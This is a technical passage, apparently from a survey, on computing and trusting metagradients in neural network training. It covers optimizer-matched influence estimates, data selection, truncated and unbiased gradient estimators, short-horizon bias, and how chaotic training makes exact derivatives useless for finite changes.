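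The correction, *AdamW-influence*, tracks how removing a training example changes the model's weights and both of Adam's running averages. It starts by removing the example's gradient from the batch, because Adam's second running average depends on the square of the gradient, so the removal is no longer equivalent to a simple shift in the weights. Tracking three quantities instead of one triples the main memory and compute requirements. The method still estimates curvature from gradients.

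Random projection would combine weights that Adam scales separately, so AdamW-influence uses a random subset of the weights instead. For GPT-2, Deng and colleagues averaged the results from ten subsets of 512 weights each, a tiny fraction of the model.

They then removed individual examples from single updates, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects:

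| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multilayer perceptron, MNIST digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
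| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer raised the correlation in every row and roughly doubled it for GPT-2. The convolutional network at the highest learning rate had the largest relative improvement, but its correlation of 0.090 is still almost useless.

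Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the perceptron with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. So the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from the more elaborate formula being better in general.

The table also shows that predictions get worse at higher learning rates. They also get worse when more training steps follow the removal. Deng and colleagues doubled the number of training examples for GPT-2 with 256-token passages, which by my arithmetic lengthened training from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, AdamW-influence's correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327, but at $10^{-5}$ it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. In the MNIST experiments, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect for removals close to the end of training, even at the highest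 learning rate.

They attribute the growing error to the linear approximation. At each step, the true change in the weights departs slightly from the linear prediction, and these departures accumulate. For weight $i$, the new error at one step is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|d_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_td_t]_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the predicted change in the weights at that step and $v_{t,i}$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. Adding these terms up along the original run gives a warning of which examples' scores are unreliable, without any retraining. On the MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

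Nonlinearity may not be the whole explanation, because errors in the estimated curvature also grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. The experiments don't separate these two effects. Comparing AdamW-influence with an exact derivative, such as MAGIC's, would separate them, but Deng and colleagues leave MAGIC to future work.

### Looking a few steps ahead to select data

If errors accumulate over many steps, a prediction about the near future may be more useful than one about the end of training. Deng and colleagues tested this by selecting data during training, which they called *online* selection. At each step, they drew a batch of candidate examples, estimated how much each would reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trained on the best ones. *Offline* selection instead completes a training run, scores every example by its effect on the final model, and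 retrains on the best-scoring ones.

Online selection with AdamW-influence matched or beat offline selection in all four of their settings, while looking only 2 to 10 steps ahead. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of an instruction dataset and tested it on questions in several languages. Test perplexity was 1.886 with online AdamW-influence, 1.957 with the offline version, 2.029 with online SGD-influence, and 2.152 with offline TracIn. When they used LoRA and kept 80% of the data, the online and offline versions of AdamW-influence were too close to separate, at 1.859 and 1.872.

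The best look-ahead depended on the learning rate. For the perceptron on MNIST, it was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Since 25 was the longest tested, the best value at the lowest rate could be higher. This fits the explanation that looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error.

Online selection has another advantage, though, because it scores examples for the model that is currently training. Offline scores come from a run on all the data, and retraining on a subset follows a different path. The experiments also lack a random baseline of the same size, so they rank the methods but don't show how much any of them improves on it.

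### Many measurements from a few exact passes

An exact backward pass avoids the errors in curvature, but 500 measurements would need 500 passes. Two methods from Chen and colleagues, MAGE and SPELL, estimate all 500 sets of scores from 50 or 100 passes.

The exact scores form a matrix $Y$, with a row $Y_q$ for each measurement and a column for each training example. One backward pass can return any weighted combination of these rows. After $B$ passes, the methods approximate each row by the closest linear combination of the $B$ returned vectors, which is the row's orthogonal projection onto their span.

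To find this projection, they need the inner product of each unknown row $Y_q$ with each measured combination $u$. Forward mode supplies it. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the example weights. Then

$$Y_q\,u^\top=\nabla\phi_q^\top\,(J u^\top).$$

The vector $Ju^\top$ is the response of the model's final weights when each example's weight changes in proportion to its entry in $u$. It is the same for every measurement, so one forward pass is enough. Each backward pass therefore comes with an additional forward pass, and a budget that counts only backward passes omits it.

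MAGE chooses combinations that capture as much as possible of the measurements' gradients. It is designed to reconstruct $Y$ with a small total squared error, which favors measurements with large scores. On CIFAR-10, the lengths of the rows of $Y$ spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the test images accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. The LDS weights every measurement equally, so SPELL estimates each row's length from the passes so far and rescales the rows to give them similar weight.

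Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They used 500 measurements for each, and retrained 300 models without a random 1% of the data to compute the LDS:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
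| SPELL | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| MAGE | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.298 | 0.434 |
| Random combinations | 0.246 | 0.357 | 0.319 | 0.454 |
| One measurement per pass | 0.223 | 0.341 | 0.268 | 0.412 |
| Combinations chosen using the exact matrix | 0.395 | 0.519 | 0.462 | 0.613 |

The exact scores, which took 500 passes, reached 0.909 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories. With 100 passes, SPELL reached about half those values.

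MAGE did worse than random combinations on this test but reconstructed the matrix much more accurately. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for random combinations and 0.78 for SPELL. MAGE makes sense if only the largest effects matter, and SPELL makes sense if every measurement matters. The lengths of the measurements' gradients ranked the rows almost perfectly, so it is possible to tell which case applies before running any passes.

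A better choice of combinations would help little. The combinations in the table's last row come from the exact matrix, which nobody would have in practice, and they still reach only 0.519 on CIFAR-10 with 100 passes. The main obstacle is that 500 different patterns of influence don't fit well into 100 dimensions.

Someone who cares about a few particular measurements is better off running exact passes for those. For broad coverage, SPELL reached 0.335 with 50 passes on CIFAR-10, not far above the 0.25 that the best existing method reached in Ilyas and Engstrom's test. The setups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is some reason to try a method that needs less compute before running 50 passes.

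### Going beyond additive effects

All these methods assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. Gunn (2026) argues in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that this assumption fails once a group is large enough, and that more computation can't reduce the resulting error. The assumption can also fail for small groups of closely related examples, such as one artist's work, even if it holds for random groups.

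In the two-source example, the derivative underestimated the effect of removing the second source, predicting a final weight of 0.152 instead of 0. The derivative is only the first term of a Taylor series, and adding more terms removes most of the error. The prediction falls to 0.040 with second-order terms and to 0.008 when third-order terms are also included.

For $n$ examples, let $x_i$ be the fraction of example $i$'s weight that we remove, so that 0 means normal training and 1 means full removal. The measurement is then

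$$f(x)=f(0)+\sum_i T^{(1)}_i x_i+\sum_{i,j}T^{(2)}_{ij}x_ix_j+\cdots.$$

The first-order coefficients are the metagradient with its sign reversed, and the second-order coefficients include interactions between pairs of examples. A million examples give a trillion second-order coefficients, too many to compute one by one.

Gunn's method computes random summaries, or *sketches*, of them instead:

1. Choose a random direction $\psi$, a vector of unit length with one complex number per example.
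2. Run training with $x=z\psi$, where $z$ is a symbol rather than a number. Every quantity in the program becomes a polynomial in $z$, which the program cuts off after some power $s$. This is forward mode extended to higher derivatives.
3. Store the final weights, which are also polynomials, and repeat with $k$ random directions.
4. To predict a removal, compute the measurement from each set of stored weights. The coefficient of $z^r$ is the $r$-th order effect in that direction. Combine the coefficients, giving each direction a factor that depends on how well it lines up with the removed examples.

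For first-order effects, the last step uses the identity

$$n\,\mathbb E\big[\langle T^{(1)},\psi\rangle\langle\psi,\mathbf 1_D\rangle\big]=\sum_{i\in D}T^{(1)}_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1_D$ has a 1 for each example in the removed set $D$ and a 0 for the others. A similar identity holds for each higher order, provided the random directions are complex. Nobody has to choose the measurement before training, which is an advantage over MAGIC even when only first-order effects matter.

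The method's guarantee depends on an assumption that Gunn calls *stability*. In its simpler form, it requires

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F\le2^{-\omega(r)},$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of order $r$, and $\omega(r)$ grows faster than $r$. Higher-order effects must therefore shrink very quickly. The assumption applies to the measurement as a function of the data, so the weights themselves may be unstable if the measurement is not.

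For a fixed number of removals, the error is then at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The number of sketches grows as $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, apart from smaller factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many sketches. Each sketch takes somewhat more compute than a training run and stores a few copies of the model.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formulas in the proof give roughly 60,000 sketches. Proofs like this usually overstate what a method needs in practice, but even a few hundred sketches would be infeasible for a large model. Retraining without the chosen examples takes one run per question, so sketching is worthwhile only if there are many questions.

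The only test so far used microgpt, a minimal language model that Gunn trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names, one name at a time. The estimated coefficients shrank fast enough to satisfy the stability assumption. Gunn then predicted how the loss on the name "max" would change if the model were trained without the 18 names that contain the letter x. With 500 sketches, predictions with second- or third-order terms were closer to the retraining result than the linear prediction was.

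Gunn describes the experiments as extremely minimal and doesn't know how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset. The test also used modifications that make training smoother, including a much larger stabilizing constant in Adam. The objection to additivity doesn't depend on this test, though.

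## Bias from differentiating through only the last steps

Another way to save computation is to keep the backward pass exact but stop it early. *Truncation* to $K$ steps goes back through the last $K$ updates and ignores the earlier ones, so it needs only $K$ backward steps and the last $K$ training states, however long training was.

### What truncation drops

Stopping at step $T-K$ splits the metagradient in two:

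$$\frac{d\phi}{dz}=\underbrace{\sum_{t=T-K}^{T-1}\lambda_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}}_{\text{kept}}+\underbrace{\lambda_{T-K}\,\frac{ds_{T-K}}{dz}}_{\text{dropped}}.$$

The dropped term is the sensitivity of the state at step $T-K$ to the metaparameters, multiplied by the sensitivity of the outcome to that state. Truncation treats that state as if the metaparameters had no influence on it.

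In the example with two data sources, the derivative of the final weight with respect to the second source's share becomes:

| Curvature $h$ | Last 5 steps | All 20 steps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.878 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 25% |

Truncation loses the most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Early effects survive there and every step contributes about the same amount, so the last five of 20 steps give only a quarter of the total. Truncation loses little where the curvature is high, because later training erases the effects of early steps. It also underestimates the derivative with respect to the learning rate. All 20 steps contribute equally to that derivative, so $K=5$ gives 0.338 instead of 1.351.

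In data attribution, an example that training uses only once, before the truncation point, gets a score of exactly zero. With $K=1$ and plain gradient descent, only examples in the last batch have nonzero scores, and those scores are gradient similarities. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls this case Jacobian-free backpropagation because it never needs the Jacobian of one state with respect to another.

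Truncation is harmless if the metaparameters don't act before the cut, as in Engstrom and colleagues' data-selection experiments, because then $ds_{T-K}/dz$ is zero.

### A bound for strongly convex losses

A loss is *strongly convex* if its curvature is at least some positive number $\alpha$ in every direction, at every point. For plain gradient descent on such a loss, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, proved that the error from truncation is at most

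$$\frac{(1-\eta\alpha)^K}{\eta\alpha}\,\|\nabla\phi\|\,M,$$

where $M$ is the largest direct effect of the metaparameters at any dropped step, and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most one divided by the largest curvature. Each step backward multiplies the length of the adjoint by at most $1-\eta\alpha$. After $K$ steps it has shrunk by at least $(1-\eta\alpha)^K$, and the contributions from before the cut add up to at most a geometric series, which gives the $1/(\eta\alpha)$.

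The bias therefore shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, but the rate depends on the curvature in the flattest direction. In the two-source example, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 takes 44 steps if that curvature is 1 and about 4,600 if it is 0.01.

Neural networks don't meet the condition. A network with more weights than its data can determine has flat directions, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The curvature is also negative in some directions during training, which makes the adjoint grow. Shaban and colleagues' other version of the bound requires strong convexity only around the last $K$ states, but it includes a factor of $2^{T-K+1}$, because each earlier step might double the adjoint. For 1,000 training steps and $K=100$, that factor is about $10^{271}$.

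Their result for tuning is more encouraging. If the loss is strongly convex, the measurement doesn't depend directly on the metaparameters, and some further conditions hold, then even $K=1$ gives a direction that improves the measurement. Repeated small changes in such directions can reach the same kind of stopping point as exact gradients. In their experiments, tuning with truncated gradients often worked about as well as tuning with full ones, in half the time and with much less memory.

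That is less reassuring for attribution. Tuning can still reach a good result when a gradient has the wrong proportions, because another gradient is computed at the next point. But determining which of two data sources had more effect on a finished model requires the proportions to be right the first time.

### How the sign can be wrong

In the two-source example, every step pushes the weight the same way, so truncation can only make the derivative too small. If early and late effects have opposite signs, truncation can also reverse the derivative's sign.

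Tallec and Ollivier designed a task called *influence balancing* to show this. The state is a row of 23 numbers. At each step, every number becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbor, except the last, which is halved. The program then adds a parameter $\theta$ to the first 10 numbers and subtracts it from the other 13. The loss depends only on the first number. Raising $\theta$ increases that number immediately, while the subtractions further along the row take many steps to affect it. In the long run, raising $\theta$ lowers the first number because there are more subtractions than additions.

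Working through the averages gives the derivative of the first number with respect to $\theta$, using only the last $K$ steps of a long run:

| $K$ | Derivative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.6 |
| 50 | −4.8 |
| 100 | −6.0 |

The true value is −6, so for small $K$, increasing $K$ makes the estimate worse. In *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) trained $\theta$ on this task with truncated gradients. Training failed with $K=1$ and $K=10$, but $\theta$ moved in the right direction with $K=100$.

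### Short horizons and the learning rate

The same kind of reversal happens with learning rates. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied learning rates that are chosen by their effect on the loss a few steps later and then used for a much longer run. The gradient here is exact, but the loss is measured too soon. They call the result *short-horizon bias*.

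Suppose a model has two weights. The first has curvature 1 and starts at its minimum, but each batch shifts the apparent minimum by a random amount with variance 1. The second has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and starts 10 units from its minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the learning rate is +0.09 after one step, +0.22 after 10 steps and −0.54 after 100. The sign changes because a higher learning rate makes the first weight fluctuate more within a few steps, while the benefit of moving the second weight faster takes many steps to build up. A tuner that uses the 10-step derivative will therefore lower the learning rate, even though raising it would reduce the expected loss after 100 steps.

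Wu and colleagues analyzed a problem like this with 1,000 dimensions and 250 training steps. A schedule chosen to minimize the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and reached a loss of 4.25. The best constant setting reached 42.19. A greedy schedule, which at each step minimized the loss one step ahead, ended at 63.86.

The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule is optimal on a quadratic loss, provided that it can choose the momentum as well as the learning rate. For gradient descent without momentum, it is also optimal if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature. On a small network trained to recognize digits, Wu and colleagues compared schedules tuned for 100 steps and for 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the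 first schedule was more than a thousand times as high. They also tried removing the noise by using a single batch for the whole look-ahead, but that made the learning rates so large that training became unstable. (The short look-ahead that worked for selecting data in Deng and colleagues' experiments didn't involve choosing a learning rate.)

An alternative is to divide the entire run into short windows, take the gradient within each one, and add up the gradients. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* by tuning Adam's learning rate for a small network on handwritten digits. They divided runs of 10,000 steps into windows of different lengths and started the learning rate at 0.001, close to the best value.

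Tuning with short windows lowered the learning rate and worsened the loss, while tuning with windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the learning rate and improved the loss. The sum of the short-window gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so it tended to point the wrong way. This sum combined strong gradients toward a higher learning rate from early windows with weak gradients toward a lower one from later windows. Each window's gradient leaves out how changes in that window affect later ones, so the calculation has to follow each step's effects to the end of training as well as cover every step.

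### When early steps corrupt the derivative

So far the target has been the derivative of the state that training reached. In many applications, the target is instead the derivative of the *solution*, the minimum that training would reach if it continued forever. Dropping early steps can make the estimate of the solution's derivative more accurate.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, analyze a problem that appears when researchers use unrolling to estimate this derivative. As the optimizer runs, its state may get steadily closer to the solution while the derivative of the state first moves *away* from the solution's derivative. This is the *curse of unrolling*. They assume that each update is a contraction, which brings any two states closer by at least a factor $\rho<1$. After $k$ steps, the error in the derivative is then at most

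$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0+k\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma e_0,$$

where $\dot e_0$ is the derivative's initial error, $e_0$ is the distance from the starting point to the solution, and $\Gamma$ describes how quickly the update's Jacobians change from place to place. The second term causes the trouble. For $\rho=0.99$, the factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ grows from 1 to about 37 over the first 100 steps before it starts to shrink. It comes from Jacobians computed far from the solution, which are the wrong ones for describing how the solution moves.

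If the backward pass leaves out the first $T'$ steps and covers the $k$ steps after them, the second term is multiplied by $\rho^{T'}$. With $\rho=0.99$ and $T'=500$, that term becomes about 150 times smaller. The first term still depends on how many steps the backward pass covers, so leaving out too many steps eventually increases the total error.

The two-source example shows this curse when we differentiate with respect to the learning rate. The solution is $\theta=w$ whatever the learning rate, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of the actual weight after $T$ steps is $0.5\,T\times0.9^{T-1}$, which peaks at 1.94 around 10 steps, falls to 1.351 at 20 and is almost zero by 100. For a 20-step run, truncating to the last five steps gives 0.338, which is closer to the solution's derivative than the full 1.351 is, but is well below the run's actual derivative.

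| Question | Correct answer | Effect of dropping early steps |
|---|---|---|
| How would this run have ended with a different setting? | Derivative of the path | Adds bias, unless the setting acts only after the cut |
| How would the minimum move? | Derivative of the solution | Can reduce the error if the run converges and the early Jacobians are misleading |

Even for the second question, truncation doesn't always help. The solution's derivative with respect to the data share $w$ is 1. Differentiating through all 20 steps gives 0.878, while using just the last five gives 0.410. In experiments on least-squares problems, Mehmood and colleagues found that truncation helped most when the optimizer converged slowly even with the best step size. With a smaller step size, the error grew little at first, and truncation was ineffective.

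They compared methods using equal amounts of computation and used the computation saved for more optimization. For instance, instead of running 500 steps and differentiating through all of them, a program could run 800 and differentiate through only the last 400. That is sensible for finding a minimum, but someone explaining a finished model can't do this because the extra steps would produce a different model.

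Warm starts have a similar effect. When researchers tune a metaparameter repeatedly, they can start each optimization from the previous solution and skip the early steps far from the minimum.

Long products of Jacobians can also explode, which is a separate reason to truncate. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compares unrolled gradients with analytically computed ones. It finds that the two agree at first but diverge as the number of steps grows, and that the unrolled gradients can become several orders of magnitude too large.

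### Unbiased estimates and their noise

Several methods avoid both truncation bias and the memory needed for a full backward pass. They use random estimates that are correct on average but add variance.

Vicol and colleagues' *persistent evolution strategies* (PES) method builds on ordinary evolution strategies, which adds random noise to the metaparameters, runs training, and multiplies the loss by the noise. The average of this product over many trials, divided by the noise's variance $\sigma^2$, estimates the gradient. Applying ordinary evolution strategies separately to short windows of training brings back truncation bias, because it ignores how noise in earlier windows affects the loss in later ones.

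PES fixes this by running $N$ copies of training in parallel. Each copy keeps its own state from window to window, draws new noise $\epsilon$ in each window, and also keeps the running sum $\xi$ of all the noise it has received. The gradient estimate for a window is

$$\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \xi^{(i)}L^{(i)},$$

where $L^{(i)}$ is copy $i$'s loss in that window. Using the running sum credits each loss to everything that could have caused it. The copies come in pairs with opposite noise, which greatly reduces the variance.

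On influence balancing, PES with 1,000 copies nearly matched exact gradients. It also found good learning-rate schedules for a 5,000-step training run using windows of only 10 steps, while ordinary evolution strategies with the same windows settled on poor ones. PES needs no backward pass and can target accuracy directly. But it estimates the gradient of a loss averaged over nearby metaparameters, and this matches the gradient of the original loss only in special cases, such as when the original loss is quadratic. Vicol and colleagues showed that the variance of the estimate grows with both the number of metaparameters and the number of windows if the gradients at different steps are independent, but falls as the number of windows rises if they are identical. In a test on a small language model, the variance first fell and then grew as the number of windows rose.

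PES suits tuning because it can update the metaparameters after every window. Attribution doesn't benefit from this because it needs the gradient for one complete run, so $N$ copies take as much compute as $N$ full runs. With two or three hyperparameters, finite differences take much less compute.

*Randomized telescoping sums* truncate by a random amount. Let $G_1, G_2, \dots, G_m$ be increasingly accurate gradients, with $G_m$ exact. The exact gradient equals $G_1$ plus all the later differences $G_n-G_{n-1}$. The simplest version samples one term of this sum and divides it by its sampling probability.

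In the two-source example, the derivatives for the last 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps are 0.410, 0.651, 0.794 and 0.878. The four terms are the first derivative, 0.410, and the successive increases, 0.242, 0.143 and 0.084. Picking one term at random, each with probability ¼, and dividing it by ¼ gives an estimate of 1.638, 0.967, 0.571 or 0.337. These average to exactly the 20-step derivative, 0.878, and the backward pass covers 12.5 steps on average instead of 20. But a single estimate is typically off by about 0.5.

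*Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (Beatson and Adams, 2019) shows that the variance and the average amount of computation can stay bounded however long the run is, but only if the later terms of the series shrink quickly enough. Otherwise, an occasional long calculation produces an enormous estimate. Their series used the loss after longer and longer training runs. When they tuned a learning rate for digit recognition, the single-term version converged faster than fixed truncation. The exact gradient reached a slightly better loss but took much longer. A version that adds up terms until a random stopping point converged very poorly. For an LSTM, an older type of language model, the method helped early in training and then fell back to the exact gradient.

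*Forward gradients* use forward mode to avoid storing past states. A program picks a random vector $v$ with an entry of +1 or −1 for each metaparameter and carries the effect of changing all of them in that direction through training. The result is the derivative of the measurement along $v$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives an unbiased estimate of the whole gradient. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization*, prove that with $P$ metaparameters and an average over $b$ random directions, the expected squared error is

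$$\frac{P-1}{b}$$

times the squared length of the gradient. For 50,000 example weights and 100 directions, the error is typically about 22 times as long as the gradient itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient's length would take about 5 million passes, whereas ordinary forward mode gets the exact answer in 50,000. Forward gradients make sense only when many noisy steps can average out, as in tuning.

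In that setting, noise can be better than bias. Shen and colleagues optimized a tiny set of artificial images so that a network trained on them would do well on real ones. With one image per class for CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 20.8% with truncated gradients, 29.4% with forward gradients and 34.1% with full unrolling. With 50 images per class, the accuracies were closer together, at 49.2%, 52.0% and 56.4%. The largest model they differentiated through was GPT-2.

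### Choosing K

The easiest approach is to increase $K$ until the results stop changing. One backward pass also gives the results for every smaller $K$, because they are its running totals. We can record the totals at, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps and check whether each derivative keeps its sign and the metaparameters keep their ranking. The derivatives' sizes usually take longer to settle than the ranking, especially where flat directions matter.

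This test can fail. On influence balancing, the derivative is 14.7 at $K=15$, 16.5 at $K=20$ and 14.2 at $K=25$. It seems to have settled at a positive value, but the correct value is −6. A similar delay could occur in training if an early choice has a small immediate effect and a large later one. The test also fails for choices that act only early, such as the learning rate during warmup or the data in the first stage of training. Their truncated derivatives are exactly zero until the backward pass reaches them, so their ranking looks stable. $K$ has to be large enough to reach the steps where the choices being compared took effect.

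If a conclusion depends on the sign of the gradient for one metaparameter, a forward-mode pass over the entire run can check that sign without requiring a choice of $K$.

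## When the derivatives explode or mislead, and how to test for it

Even an exactly computed metagradient can be useless. It describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while developers want to know the effects of finite changes, such as removing a document or raising the learning rate by 10%. In some training runs, the derivative is accurate only for changes far smaller than these.

### A chaotic training run

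Suppose a model has a single weight $x$ and the loss $L(x)=\tfrac43x^3-\tfrac32x^2$. The gradient is $4x^2-3x$, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-(4x_t^2-3x_t)=4x_t(1-x_t).$$

This is the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. A weight that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range, but from almost every starting point it never settles down. The derivative of one step is $4-8x_t$, and over many steps its size averages about 2. After 50 steps, the derivative of the final weight with respect to the starting weight is therefore typically around $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, in size. If we extrapolated from that derivative, moving the starting weight by a billionth would move the final weight by about a million, which is impossible because the weight stays between 0 and 1.

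The derivative is correct, but only for extremely small changes. From a start of 0.3, the weight after 10 steps is 0.043 and its exact derivative is −455. Here is what finite differences give:

| Change in the starting weight | Change in the final weight, per unit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | +95 |
| 0.001 | +577 |
| 0.0001 | −338 |
| 0.00001 | −444 |
| 0.000001 | −454 |

The exact derivative is nearly right for a change of $10^{-5}$ but has the wrong sign for a change of $10^{-3}$. Each further step halves the usable range on average. After 50 steps, the range is about $10^{-17}$, which is smaller than the gap between neighboring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 0.3.

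With a learning rate of 0.5, the same weight converges to the minimum at 0.75, and the derivative after 50 steps is around $10^{-15}$ instead of $10^{15}$.

### Lyapunov exponents and curvature

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast small differences grow. If $q$ is a small change to the training state at step $t$ and $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the update at that step, the exponent over the next $K$ steps is

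$$\lambda=\frac1K\ln\frac{\|J_{t+K-1}\cdots J_t\,q\|}{\|q\|}.$$

Strictly, this is a *finite-time* exponent, and the Lyapunov exponent is its limit as $K$ grows. A positive value means differences grow exponentially. For the logistic map, the exponent is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The adjoint goes through the same Jacobians in reverse, so it typically grows at the same rate.

Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the difference between two weights along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The difference shrinks if $\eta h$ is between 0 and 2. It grows if $\eta h$ is above 2, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. It also grows if $h$ is negative, because the multiplier is then greater than 1. In the example, the curvature at the minimum is 3, so a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies a difference there by −0.5, and a learning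 rate of 1 multiplies it by −2.

Networks often train close to the upper limit. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent tends to move into regions where the largest curvature is about $2/\eta$ and stay there.

Lee and colleagues measured the adjoint growing by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, an exponent of 0.004 to 0.005. At that rate, it doubled about every 140 to 175 steps. That is slow compared with the logistic map, but pretraining lasts many thousands of steps.

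The predictions also failed long before the adjoint overflowed. In windows that used 256 sequences per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. If the adjoint grew as fast in these windows as in the full run, it would have become only five to seven times larger over 400 steps, so a derivative of reasonable size can still be useless for prediction.

### Climate models and shadowing

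Climate scientists met this problem when they used adjoints to study long-run averages. In 2000, Lea, Allen and Haine tested the method on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection, to see how its long-run average state depends on a parameter. The adjoint gradient of the average grew exponentially with the length of the simulation and ended up far from the effect of actually changing the parameter.

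Averaging over steps doesn't help. In the logistic map, almost every starting weight leads to the same long-run average, 0.5, so the start has no effect on it. But the average over 50 steps includes the fiftieth weight, whose derivative is around $10^{15}$, which is still enormous after dividing by 50.

Lea, Allen and Haine got better results by averaging adjoint gradients from many simulations of intermediate length, which let them estimate the parameter's effect to within roughly 10%. Very short simulations missed effects that took time to develop, and the gradients from very long ones exploded.

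*Shadowing*, which Qiqi Wang and colleagues developed into a practical method in the 2010s, avoids the explosion by allowing the starting point to change. Suppose each step doubles any existing difference, and a metaparameter adds 1 at each step. Forward mode starts from a difference of 0 and gives 1, 3, 7, 15. But a difference that starts at −1 becomes $2\times(-1)+1=-1$, so it never grows. Changing the parameter and the starting point together gives a new path that stays close to the old one. The least-squares version finds the smallest such difference over the whole simulation and uses it to compute the derivative of the long-run average.

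This makes sense for a climate, because the starting point has no lasting effect on the average, but it doesn't suit most questions about a training run. A developer who asks how a model would have turned out with another learning rate wants to keep the same starting weights, and shadowing would give the answer for a run with different ones. The measurement also usually comes from the final weights, not from an average over the run. Training doesn't have a stable long-run average either, since the learning rate and the curvature keep changing.

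Shadowing might still work over a long stretch of training at a constant learning rate, if the weights fluctuate around a steady level. The measurement would then be an average over that stretch, such as the average loss. Even then, the shadowing path may not be typical of the paths training would take with the new setting.

### When training can settle in different places

A derivative can also mislead when training converges. Metz and colleagues use the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$ as an example, which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.6. They start the weight at −1.2 and use gradient descent with momentum, which keeps the weight moving in its previous direction. With low momentum, the weight settles at 0. With more, it crosses the hump between the minima and settles in the deeper one. With still more, it swings between the two before settling in one.

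As the number of steps grows, the plot of the final loss against the momentum setting becomes a series of plateaus separated by cliffs. The derivative is close to zero on a plateau, even if a slightly higher setting would send the weight to the other minimum. On a cliff it is huge, but we can't use it to work out how high the cliff is.

Real networks can be just as sensitive. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for only 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all the randomness fixed. The weights followed similar paths at first but ended up very different.

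Their remedy was to smooth the landscape by averaging the loss over random settings near the current one:

$$\mathcal L(z)=\mathbb E_{n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[L(z+\sigma n)\big].$$

We can estimate the gradient of this average by backpropagating through training at each random setting, or by using evolution strategies, which need only the losses. Metz and colleagues combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance. Early in their experiment, backpropagation's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower than evolution strategies', but by the end it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. Averaging many exact derivatives is therefore a poor way to smooth the landscape once some of them have exploded.

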